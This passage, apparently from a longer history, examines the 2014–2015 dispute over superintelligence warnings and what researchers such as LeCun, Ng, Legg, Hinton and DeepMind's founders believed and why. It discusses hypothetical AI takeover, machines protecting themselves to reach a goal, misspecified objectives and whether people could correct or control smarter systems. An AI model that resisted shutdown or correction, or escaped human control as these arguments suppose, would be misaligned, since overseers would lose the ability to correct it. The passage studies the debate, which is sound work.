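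Bengio, one of the leading critics of the warnings, thought that advances in AI capabilities had helped to cause the alarm, though he did not think they justified it. AI had disappointed people for so long that he used to think the field should be called "artificial stupidity". Then researchers demonstrated machines that produced English sentences or recognised what was in a picture, which anyone could understand. He told Knight that people connected these demonstrations with all the science fiction they had seen and became afraid. However, he was guessing about the public, and gave no evidence about Musk, Hawking or Gates in particular.

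### The founders of Vicarious

Sofge also interviewed Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, a Californian start-up in which Musk had invested. Musk was partly referring to Vicarious when he spoke to CNBC in June 2014 about keeping an eye on AI, and he said he had not invested for a return. The other backers included Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel, according to *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (High, 2016).

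George told Popular Science that the AI community was "a long way away from building anything that could be a concern". He thought researchers had an obligation to teach the public "the difference between Hollywood and reality". Musk had written that the leading AI companies were taking great steps to ensure safety, so Sofge asked Phoenix how much time and money Vicarious spent on guarding against superintelligence. Sofge concluded from his answer that the company was doing nothing about it. The answer shows that safety work at Vicarious, one of the companies Musk was watching, was not what alarmed him. It does not prove Musk wrong, because his Edge comment named DeepMind and not Vicarious.

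Vicarious's founders were optimistic about AI. Phoenix said in the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015) that most systems of the day, such as Siri and Google's self-driving car, could do only very narrow tasks. Vicarious wanted to build something closer to human intelligence. In an interview for ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine*, he said he expected its effect on the world to be "far bigger" than that of the car or the personal computer. The article put a proper product 15 or 20 years away. If a company hopes to sell human-like AI within twenty years, safety research that takes twenty years would have to start immediately. George's reassurance is about what researchers could build in 2015, so it doesn't address this problem.

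The people Sofge quoted side by side also didn't think much of one another's work. During his Reddit session, LeCun called Vicarious, George's company, "mostly hype" and said that its only demonstration was far behind what ordinary image networks could do, according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. Although both men thought nobody was close to superintelligence, they disagreed about which research was getting closer.

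### Critics from other parts of AI

Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman often appeared in the same articles as Ng and LeCun. Both were established AI researchers but not pioneers of deep learning, so their opinions are evidence about the wider field, not about the people who produced the ImageNet or Atari results. Etzioni, a University of Washington professor who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the popular dystopian vision wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He later surveyed AI experts on the question, and MIT Technology Review published a sharp reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

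In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), Littman, of Brown University, said that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic, but that some nearer dangers were. He mentioned trading programs that crash the economy, and power grids that overreact to small fluctuations and cut off large numbers of people. Such a grid does what its designers specified in a situation they failed to foresee, and Russell worries that a much more capable machine will do the same. Littman rejected the warnings about conscious machines, but his examples are small cases of Russell's warning, which doesn't depend on consciousness.

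### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Etzioni's objection is the most important one in this group, and LeCun made it too. According to Etzioni, people who fear AI assume that a smart computer "will create its own goals, and have its own will". He considered intelligence and free will entirely different things. LeCun later told TIME that he thinks evolution gave the desire to dominate to species that live in social hierarchies, as humans do. Orangutans are clever but not social, he said, and have no such desire. A machine has no such evolutionary history, so on this view it would not acquire the desire just by becoming more intelligent.

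Bostrom and Russell accept the premise, since the machine in their argument protects itself and gathers resources only as a means to a goal that people gave it. Muehlhauser made this reply to LeCun, and Alexander made it to Etzioni, adding that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that machines which don't create their own goals are "exactly the problem". LeCun's orangutans illustrate the point, because people have cleared much of the animals' forest to grow palm oil and sell timber, not to dominate them.

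Etzioni's argument works only if "autonomy" means choosing one's own ultimate goals, which nobody needs to assume a machine will do. A machine can also be autonomous in the sense that it acts without asking a person to approve each step. The Atari program already did that inside its games, and a self-driving car must do it on the road. Ramez Naam, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, argued that customers would not want a car with its own opinions, one that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. He is probably right, but the same customers will pay for a car that needs no supervision.

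The second kind of autonomy is a design decision, which gives Etzioni's side a better argument than the one about free will. If builders keep capable systems as advisers, or give them only small and finite tasks, much of the danger goes away. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, came close to this position in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). He saw the danger in letting systems reproduce and giving the offspring autonomy, a step that people can decline to take. He did not believe that merely connecting AI programs together would set off a chain reaction.

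In a later debate with Russell and Bengio, which Parlons Futur reproduces, LeCun made a related point about a robot that fetches coffee. Once it has brought the coffee, he wrote, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and its owner can turn it off. He thus conceded that the robot has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives. That hardly matters for fetching coffee, but a machine told to maximise a company's profits never finishes, so it always has a reason to stay on. The disagreement is then about whether people will build machines with open-ended goals and let them act unsupervised, which can't be settled by the nature of intelligence.

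### Would disaster take many stupid mistakes?

LeCun argued in the Facebook post that nobody competent would build robots that could take over. He said a takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and a complete disregard for safety. He compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that cannot be turned off, no seat belts and no brakes.

The word "conjunction" carries most of the argument. If a disaster requires $n$ separate mistakes, and each has probability $p$, the chance that all of them happen is

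$$p^n$$

provided the mistakes are independent. Take five mistakes with a one-in-ten chance each, figures chosen only for illustration, and the result is one in 100,000. If a single cause can produce all five, such as a race to be first to market, the chance may be nearly as high as that of the race itself. LeCun gave no reason to think that the mistakes would be independent.

Muehlhauser disputed that many mistakes are necessary at all, and quoted Russell's point about objectives that leave something out. A system with such an objective will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The simplest case has two variables and a fixed budget:

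$$x_1 + x_2 = B$$

Suppose people care about both $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the designer's objective includes only $x_1$. The solution that scores best on that objective is $x_1 = B$ and $x_2 = 0$. Leaving out $x_2$ is an easy mistake to make, and it is enough to produce this result. LeCun wrote that a takeover would need a machine "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", but no one in this example designed anything malevolent. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, had already complained that people tend to turn any complex new idea into "a familiar cliché", and LeCun's post does mention the Terminator.

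Russell's example shows how a machine can come to do something its designers hate, but not that they would be unable to stop it. LeCun's case is stronger on this point. In the later debate he said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to provide a way of adding new terms when it misbehaved. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of the AI company Numenta, said with similar confidence in Sherman's article that people "can easily change direction" if a threat appears. They are right about most technology, because engineers see a failure and fix it. That approach doesn't work if the first serious failure is irreversible or the machine resists correction.

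LeCun's comparison with cars is less comforting than he intended. Cars have always had brakes, since nobody could use one without them. But manufacturers sold cars without safety belts for about half a century, because a car works well without belts until it crashes. The builders of advanced AI will surely want an off switch, which is more like brakes, but protection against a rare failure that no customer has yet seen is more like safety belts.

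In the part of the post that Muehlhauser ignored as a joke, LeCun proposed building a second, specialised AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a malevolent general one. He reasoned that it would win because it could devote all its power to that aim, while its opponent would also be trying to take over the world. He raised the idea again in the debate with Russell and Bengio, so he was at least half serious. His argument assumes that both machines have the same computing resources, but Muehlhauser and Russell worry about a machine that gathers resources early, possibly before anyone realises it must be destroyed.

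### Hype and lost funding

LeCun's earliest complaint was about hype rather than superintelligence. In October 2013 Vicarious (2013) announced that its software could solve up to 90% of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. On Google+, LeCun called the claim "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". Readers of a mailing list on brain-inspired software copied his post into their thread, *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (Jeff, 2013). He objected that the company had chosen its own test data, and that recognising objects in photographs is much harder. Dileep George of Vicarious answered that the 90% came from 10,000 puzzles downloaded from Google's own service, and promised results on standard tests.

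LeCun also wrote in the post that AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims to impress investors or funding agencies and then could not deliver. This had happened to neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s, and his own career had run through the second slump. The psychologist Gary Marcus quoted the post in January 2014 in an essay that Integral Options reprinted as *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014). The essay also quotes Steven Pinker, who responded "We're back in 1985!" to a newspaper story about brain-like chips.

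So LeCun was already using the argument against people who promised too much when Musk and Hawking gave their warnings. It applied to the warnings as well because a claim that superintelligence may arrive within ten years, like a start-up's press release, leads the public to expect that the technology is nearly there. Bengio's worry was different because he expected investors and students to be frightened away rather than disappointed. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reports a similar fear among senior researchers, who thought a paper on the risks of AI might hurt the field's funding.

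The argument is a good reason to speak carefully, and it counts heavily against Musk's timeline. But it has no bearing on whether the danger is real, because a warning can cost a field money even if it is true and bring money in even if it is false. Musk's gift of $10 million for safety research brought money in whether or not he was right. The argument also supports statements like Russell's, which named no early date, more than it supports silence.

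Some people in AI doubted at the time that another collapse was coming. The researcher Ben Goertzel wrote on his blog, Multiverse According to Ben (2014), that a cynic might expect one, but that machine learning was already valuable in Google's search and advertising. Earlier waves had depended much more on promises. Goertzel's forecast held up better than LeCun's fear. The warnings continued for a decade, and Bengio eventually added his own, but companies kept investing heavily in the field.

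## Which AI researchers endorsed the warnings, and what had convinced them?

Popular Science and Fusion had contrasted researchers who built AI, such as Ng and LeCun, with famous people who did not. On 22 May 2015 Scott Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with a list of AI researchers who took superintelligence seriously. He complained that journalists kept quoting "the same couple of cherry-picked AI researchers" without mentioning that others disagreed. Some people on his list did disagree, but several expected superintelligence without fearing it, and most of those who feared it had said so before the ImageNet win of 2012.

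### Alexander's list

Alexander included only people of high standing in AI or machine learning, meaning full professors with many highly cited papers or well-respected scientists at big companies. Each also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". Because of the "and/or", the list could include researchers who looked forward to superintelligence as well as those who feared it.

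Ten of the twelve people he chose were alive in 2015. The other two were Irving Good and the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in the early 1950s that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

People at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which both wanted more work on AI safety, helped Alexander with the post. Two days later, Krakovna (2015) recommended it on the Future of Life Institute's website in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Alexander looked only for researchers who shared the concern, so his list can't show how common it was, but the list does refute Popular Science's claim that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried.

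One commenter had a different doubt, that AI may attract people who already believe in superintelligence, just as astrophysicists may be so ready to believe in microbes on Mars because people with that hope are more likely to enter the field. Alexander answered that anyone who rejects AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant has "ruled out ever trusting anyone". That is a fair reply to a critic who uses both arguments, but the commenter was right about at least two people on the list. Shane Legg took up AI research because of a forecast he had already made, and Jürgen Schmidhuber has wanted to build a machine smarter than himself since he was about fifteen.

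The table covers the ten living researchers. Its dates come from the earliest statements that Alexander quotes or that publications and press reports document, so some researchers may have held their views for longer.

| Researcher | Field | Link to the deep-learning results of 2012–2015 | Earliest dated statement | Reason or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | General AI, Berkeley | None direct | May 2014, article in The Independent | A very capable machine may have the wrong objective |
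| David McAllester | Machine-learning theory, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | None direct | 2009, Asilomar meeting | Nobody can predict the date, and machines may improve themselves |
| Hans Moravec | Robotics, formerly Carnegie Mellon | None direct | Late 1990s, *Robot* | Human-level machines by 2040, which he welcomed |
| Shane Legg | Reinforcement learning and theory, DeepMind | Direct: co-author of the *Nature* Atari paper | 2008, doctoral thesis | A superintelligent machine would have something near absolute power |
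| Steve Omohundro | Machine learning and vision, formerly Illinois | None direct | 2008, *Basic AI Drives* | Advanced systems will share certain dangerous drives |
| Murray Shanahan | Cognitive robotics, Imperial College London | None direct | 2015, *The Technological Singularity* | The step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be very fast |
| Marcus Hutter | Mathematical theory of AI, Australian National University | Indirect: supervised Legg | 2012, *Can Intelligence Explode?* | Machine minds will compete on ever faster computers |
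| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Neural networks, Lugano | Direct: his group developed a widely used network | By 2012, a paper on self-improving machines | Nobody can control much smarter systems for long |
| Richard Sutton | Reinforcement learning, Alberta | Indirect: the Atari program used his ideas | January 2015, conference talk | Human-level AI may well come within a lifetime, outside human control |
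| Andrew Davison | Robot vision, Imperial College London | None direct | 2006, by his own account | Fast progress in computing and robot vision |

Only Legg and Schmidhuber had a direct part in the deep-learning results. Schmidhuber's group developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network whose memory makes it well suited to speech and text. In the Reddit answers that FastML collected in March 2015, he listed records that Google, Microsoft and IBM had set with LSTM the year before. Sutton had contributed earlier by discovering temporal difference learning, in which a program corrects an estimate by comparing it with a later one. The formula for $y$ in the Atari system is a version of it.

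### Superintelligence without alarm

Moravec, Davison, Hutter and Schmidhuber all thought superintelligence plausible or likely but did not join the warnings. Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs. Davison wrote that he was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp" and wanted scientists and the public to discuss the subject, but he mostly declined to predict what would happen.

Hutter expected a "speed explosion", which differs from the intelligence explosion Good described. If a society of software minds moves to a computer twice as fast, it lives through twice as much in a year, but its members are no more intelligent. He thought competition for computing resources might then produce more intelligent minds. He mentioned almost in passing that the value of an individual life would suddenly drop.

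Schmidhuber told Reddit users that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans", and he called Russell's concerns reasonable. But he described himself as an optimist because he expected such machines to be interested mainly in one another. He said that people are far cleverer than ants but kill only the few that come indoors, and that all the world's ants weigh about as much as all its people. He also argued that advanced robots would have little reason to fight over the Earth's surface, since the asteroid belt offers more material and the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light.

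Hawking made the opposite point with his flooded anthill. The two comparisons differ on whether the machines will compete with people for resources. Schmidhuber may be right about robots already in the asteroid belt, but engineers would build the first ones on Earth, where people depend on the nearest metal and electricity.

He was not calm because he thought the technology was far off. He said that the field was in the "ignition phase" of an explosion, and that computers in 2035 would be more than 10,000 times faster for the same price. That assumes a doubling about every eighteen months:

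$$2^{20/1.5} \approx 10{,}000$$

Schmidhuber was not alarmed, even though he was very close to the results, expected rapid progress and doubted that people could stay in control. He was optimistic because of his guess about what goals the machines would have.

Sutton agreed that what the warnings described might happen, but he seems to have minded it less than the people who issued them. In his talk at the Future of Life Institute's conference in January 2015, he said that AIs "will not be under our control" and that "superintelligent slaves" would become adversaries. He wanted laws and institutions to make sure things went well, but he also thought it inevitable that ordinary humans would matter less. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) gives his odds as 25% for AI by 2030 and 10% that it never comes.

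### What the dates show

Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Shanahan clearly treated superintelligence as a danger. Legg, Omohundro and McAllester had done so by 2009, three years before the 2012 ImageNet results. Moravec and Davison had also formed their expectations about superintelligence by then, so at least five of the ten took it seriously before 2012.

The later dates are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind late. Editors and conference organisers began asking for opinions on the subject in 2014 and 2015, and Sutton's date is when he spoke at one such conference. Russell's first dated statement comes after ImageNet, but in a comment on Edge he credited the argument to "Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, and others". Omohundro's paper appeared in 2008, and Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s.

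In the statements Alexander reprints, no researcher cites ImageNet, Atari or any other deep-learning result as the reason for concern. Davison comes closest, citing "incredible recent progress" in his own field of computer vision. But he had held his view since 2006, and he credited it to Bayesian methods, cheap processors and a book by Ray Kurzweil.

McAllester's reason was uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive, not progress in the field. He liked to quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said that it would come in between five and five hundred years, and he thought it prudent to study the problem. He told The New Yorker that he would be uncomfortable claiming to be "ninety-nine per cent certain that we are safe for fifty years". A sceptic who agrees with him accepts at least a 1% risk of catastrophe within fifty years, which would be high for any other technology.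 McAllester was not in a hurry, however, because he expected the first general AI systems to be safe and to provide a good test bed for safety methods.

Deep learning probably did more to change how other researchers received these arguments, judging by two meetings that The New Yorker describes. In 2009 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main professional association for AI, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California to discuss the effects of their work. McAllester led the group on long-term risks. Its members wanted more technical research, but they feared raising unfounded alarm and mostly preferred to work on nearer problems. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped organise the group, summed up the mood as "it's not going to happen". In January 2015 many prominent researchers met Bostrom and others in Puerto Rico, heard much the same arguments, and signed an open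 letter asking for safety research.

Deep learning had become the dominant approach in the field between the two meetings. Russell told the magazine that almost everyone he spoke to had seen progress "they just didn't expect". In October 2014, for example, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that a machine able to describe the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the network did not understand what it saw. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, was more impressed. He had once felt that AI had "gaping holes", but after the success in computer vision it was no longer obvious to him that any components were missing.

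Mitchell's remark is good evidence that a capability result changed an expert's estimate of what was possible, although he was not talking about danger. The comparison of the two meetings is weaker evidence about deep learning in particular, because Google's purchase of DeepMind, Bostrom's book and the warnings by Hawking and Musk also came between them. Even Russell's example of surprising progress was a four-legged robot that kept its balance when kicked, and engineers at the time mostly controlled such robots with hand-designed mathematics.

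### Shane Legg's forecast

Legg's case is the most informative on the list because he was worried early and later helped produce one of the main results. He put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. He told TIME in 2023 that he had made this forecast more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2003 he started a doctorate in Lugano to learn more about AI.

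Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the thesis that followed, studied a mathematical model called AIXI, which Hutter had devised. AIXI is an ideal learner. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives each program $p$ the weight

$$w(p) = 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs, weighted in this way. No real computer can do this, since there are infinitely many programs to consider. But the model let Legg reason about what an extremely intelligent machine would do without knowing how to build one.

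He concluded that such a machine would come close to "absolute power" and that people who prepared in advance might avert disaster. His argument doesn't involve neural networks. Hutter supervised the thesis and Schmidhuber co-advised it, so three of the ten researchers Alexander named belong to one small research circle, and their opinions should not count as independent.

Legg did connect the danger with deep learning in a London talk on 31 October 2009, which Wood (2009) summarised two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that replicated deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning), and scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then build brain-like systems,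 and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop. A program almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a supercomputer. Legg expected there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

He gave this talk three years before ImageNet, so he was predicting what deep learning would do. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and the company built its Atari player from two of the ingredients in his scenario. In a January 2015 interview, excerpted in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that a 2006 paper by Hinton had revived neural networks, that DeepMind considered reinforcement learning equally important, and that joining the two had "resulted in the Atari game player".

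In 2011 Legg also answered questions for LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, which included Schmidhuber and Littman too. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance that humanity would die out within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He partly agreed with Ng about what to do. He said some theoretical questions were worth studying, but an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until researchers understood how such an AI would work.

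The interviewer asked Legg what achievement would convince him that human-level AI was at most five years away. Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and carry its understanding from one game to another. The Atari system made substantial progress on the first ability, but it was not built to have the second, since each game had a separate network.

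Even so, the result did not change his forecast. He gave 2028 as the even-odds date around 2000, in 2011 and in 2023. If the Atari system had alarmed him, he would probably have given an earlier date. He seems instead to have seen it as progress roughly on schedule.

### The ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they made two unusual demands, according to The New Yorker: Google could never use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to full AI. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, 1843 magazine reported in *DeepMind and Google*. So the founders were probably asking for safeguards before they published the Atari preprint that December, and certainly before Hawking, Musk or Gates made their famous statements.

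The founders would have seen the Atari results inside the company before anyone else did, so the date alone doesn't rule out that those results prompted their demand for a board and a ban on military work. Legg's record makes that unlikely, at least in his case. The founders may also have had a self-interested motive, because both conditions would help them keep control of a company they no longer owned.

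Coverage of Google's purchase of DeepMind soon included the ethics board. In early February 2014, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was "so worried about" that it had insisted on a board, and whether this was a routine precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction. This complicates the idea that money set off the public concern. People who became uneasy about AI after reading about the purchase may have been reacting to the price, or to the news that the people selling the technology thought it needed supervision.

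The board had little visible effect. Hassabis discussed it in a December 2014 interview with MIT Technology Review, but other outlets disagreed about whether it existed yet. Business Insider's headline, *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* (2014), implied that it did, whereas 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* described it as still to come. By 2016 Google had not named the members. Hassabis then said that DeepMind's engineers did not need ethical advice on their experiments, according to Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). "It's more about getting everyone up to speed," he said. The other condition did not last either. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported that by April 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces. The demand is therefore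 good evidence of what the founders wanted in 2013, but it does little to show that anyone supervised the research afterwards.

### What DeepMind's founders said in 2015

All three founders signed the open letter of January 2015. In a joint statement on Edge that year, *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that they had argued for years that people should take the safety and ethics of AI very seriously. But they rejected the suggestion that human-level AI might be just around the corner. They said the remaining problems would need "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to deal with "subtle safety and ethical questions".

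Hassabis sounded more relaxed at a news conference in February, the month of the *Nature* paper. He said the field was "many, many decades away" from any technology that should worry people, which on its own would be as firm a dismissal as any of Ng's. But in his next sentence, also quoted in TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*, he said it was "good to start the conversation now".

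Suleyman went further in June, telling a Bloomberg conference that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", according to Business Insider's *Google*. He described AI as a tool whose capabilities people limit, like washing machines and tractors, and spent several minutes on natural disasters as the more urgent problem. Ng had used the word "distraction" four months earlier, but in defense of attention to jobs.

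These statements are compatible with the ethics board if the question is when to start preparing. Someone can believe a danger is decades away and still want a committee in place early. LeCun took that position in January 2015, and Hassabis's record fits it quite well.

The founders' views on timing are harder to reconcile. In his 2011 answers, Legg put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If "many, many decades" means at least thirty-five years, Hassabis was confidently predicting an outcome that Legg had given only about a one in ten chance. An ambiguous phrase in the joint essay obscures the disagreement. "A generation of talented researchers" can mean about thirty years, as most readers would assume, or a large group of young scientists, and Legg could accept the second meaning without changing his 50% estimate for 2028.

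Suleyman and Legg disagreed about the danger itself. Suleyman compared AI to a tractor and considered the danger a distraction from more important risks. Legg had written of a machine with nearly absolute power and called AI the century's greatest risk. The joint essay also leaves out this disagreement. It mentions safety and ethics, but its only reference to extinction is a remark about "doomsday images" in the media.

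Their audiences may explain part of the difference. Legg made his most worrying statements in a thesis, at a small London meeting and on a specialist forum, mostly before DeepMind existed. Hassabis and Suleyman were speaking publicly for a Google company when journalists kept asking about killer robots. But Legg's views had not softened by 2023, when he was leading DeepMind's work on the safety of human-level AI. He told TIME that he brought up the risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, and that many people had found such talk "completely bonkers". In 2015, Legg clearly shared the fears behind the warnings, Suleyman publicly dismissed them as a distraction, and Hassabis, the chief executive, was somewhere in between.

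### Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever

Hinton and Sutskever, two of the three researchers who won ImageNet in 2012, do not appear on Alexander's list. On 21 May 2015, the day before Alexander published his essay, The Guardian published *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015), in which Hinton, interviewed in London, predicted that computers would have something like common sense within a decade.

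He based this on a particular result. A deep-learning program can represent each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, and adjust the numbers until they reflect how people use the word. The program can then do arithmetic with meanings:

$$v(\text{Paris}) - v(\text{France}) + v(\text{Italy}) \approx v(\text{Rome})$$

Subtracting France from Paris leaves roughly the idea of a capital city, and adding Italy gives Rome. Hinton hoped to represent whole thoughts in the same way, which might let a machine reason and hold a natural conversation. So a deep-learning result raised his expectations of what AI would soon do, but it did not make him agree with Musk. He said he was "more scared about the things that have already happened", and he worried that better technology would help the US National Security Agency (NSA) spy on people.

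The next day Hinton gave the main talk at a Royal Society conference, where The New Yorker's reporter overheard him talking with Bostrom. Hinton expected full AI "no sooner than 2070", but he described himself as "in the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he continued the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

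When the reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton compared it to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that a baby can, thanks to biology, but that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. This is close to the central claim of the warnings. Hinton rejected Musk's timetable and was more afraid of governments, but he did not say that a superintelligent machine would be safe. He did not start campaigning on the subject until years later, and called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

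Legg and Hinton both worked for Google in 2015 and knew the deep-learning results firsthand. Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, while Hinton expected it no earlier than 2070. They can't both have derived such different forecasts from those results.

Sutskever left much less of a record. In 2014 he was at Google, where he used LSTM networks to translate English into French, and he took no prominent part in the public argument. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that Musk helped to fund. He and Greg Brockman wrote in its launch announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society if built or used incorrectly.

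## Did the quoted dismissals represent the field?

Neither Alexander's list nor the articles he was answering can show how common an opinion was, because the writers chose whom to quote. Better evidence comes from what the quoted researchers signed and told their colleagues, and from surveys of people no journalist had picked. By that evidence, Ng and LeCun were typical in treating the danger as distant. But most researchers surveyed in 2016 also considered it a real problem, which readers would not have guessed from the headlines.

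### How journalists chose whom to quote

Sofge wrote in Popular Science that he picked his interviewees for their "research history and professional experience related to machine learning and deep learning", and not for opinions they had already published. If he followed that sensible rule, he didn't select for known sceptics. But the online article quoted only four people, LeCun, Bengio, George and Phoenix, and the last two ran the same company, Vicarious, which Sofge considered relevant partly because Musk had invested in it.

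Four people can easily agree by chance. Suppose that a third of all researchers had been seriously worried. A random group of four would still contain no worried member about one time in five:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.20$$

If the two founders of Vicarious count as one opinion, the figure rises to about 0.30.

Other sceptics volunteered their views. Littman (2015) published an essay on Live Science on 28 January, the day Gates answered questions on Reddit, and called an enslaved humanity "a trope of science fiction that will likely never arrive". He was responding to headlines such as "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". Researchers who thought the coverage was fine had less reason to write such an essay, so opinion pages probably over-represented those who were annoyed by it.

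After that, journalists kept quoting the same researchers. The Fusion interview, on Splinter, introduced Ng as someone who "builds artificial intelligence systems for a living" and contrasted him with Musk and Hawking, who were "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Fortune (2015) printed Ng's view that the hype about superintelligence was overblown, and six months later Higginbotham opened another Fortune article by saying Ng was not worried about killer robots. Popular Science ran LeCun's comments online and then in print, and Naam and Alexander both quoted him on their blogs. Alexander wrote his own list, on Slate Star Codex, in reply to the unworried researchers Naam had named.

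Seven people made most of the well-known dismissals: Ng, LeCun, Bengio, George, Phoenix, Etzioni and Littman. In 2015, two of the field's conferences alone had more than 1,600 authors.

### What the open letter committed its signatories to

All four people Sofge quoted had also signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January, seventeen days before Gates's remarks. It began with just over 70 signatories, including the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists LeCun, Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever and Etzioni among the prominent names, alongside Musk, Hawking and Bostrom.

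Musk and LeCun could both sign the letter because its recommendations are so modest. The signatories agree that AI research is progressing steadily and will increasingly affect society. They recommend research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They end by saying that such research is timely and that scientists can already start on specific projects.

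Someone who worried only about faulty self-driving cars could agree with every sentence of the text. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", and the only dangers it mentions are unspecified "pitfalls". Its closest link to the warnings is a reference to the panel on long-term AI futures that Horvitz convened in 2008–09.

The signatories attached a 12-page document on research priorities, which included the fear of losing control of advanced AI among many other subjects. University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) called the letter "rather modest" and considered most of the attached list, which included privacy, reasonable. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined the letter that August while deciding whether AI risk deserved its attention. Its staff wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that they did not know how far the signatories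 meant to endorse research on loss of control.

GiveWell thought the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories meant to endorse such research, experts took the problem seriously. If they didn't, then people well placed to examine the problem had signed without engaging with it, and perhaps nobody was examining it properly. The second argument is weaker than the first, because careless signing would be evidence that experts had neglected the question but wouldn't make the danger itself any more likely.

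The letter does partly conflict with one thing Ng said. He had defended his lack of interest by saying that he did not know how to work on the problem. The signatories declared that useful work could start at once, but they didn't specify work on superintelligence.

Ng is not among the prominent signatories listed on the institute's website. He is also not among the earliest signatories, whom AI Magazine listed when it printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* in its winter 2015 issue. By then nearly 7,000 people had signed, and anyone could sign online, so his absence from these two short lists doesn't prove that he refused.

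Journalists made the letter sound far more alarming than it was. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) told CNET readers that a "sociopathic supercomputer" was decades away but that experts were already trying to stave off the worst. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* rightly complained that such headlines misrepresented a "remarkably even-handed" document. But later that month, the same magazine used four of the signatories to show that AI researchers knew better than Gates. Although neither LeCun nor Bengio had changed his mind, readers that month could have seen their opinions presented both as part of an appeal to save mankind and as proof that mankind was in no danger.

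### The symposium at NIPS

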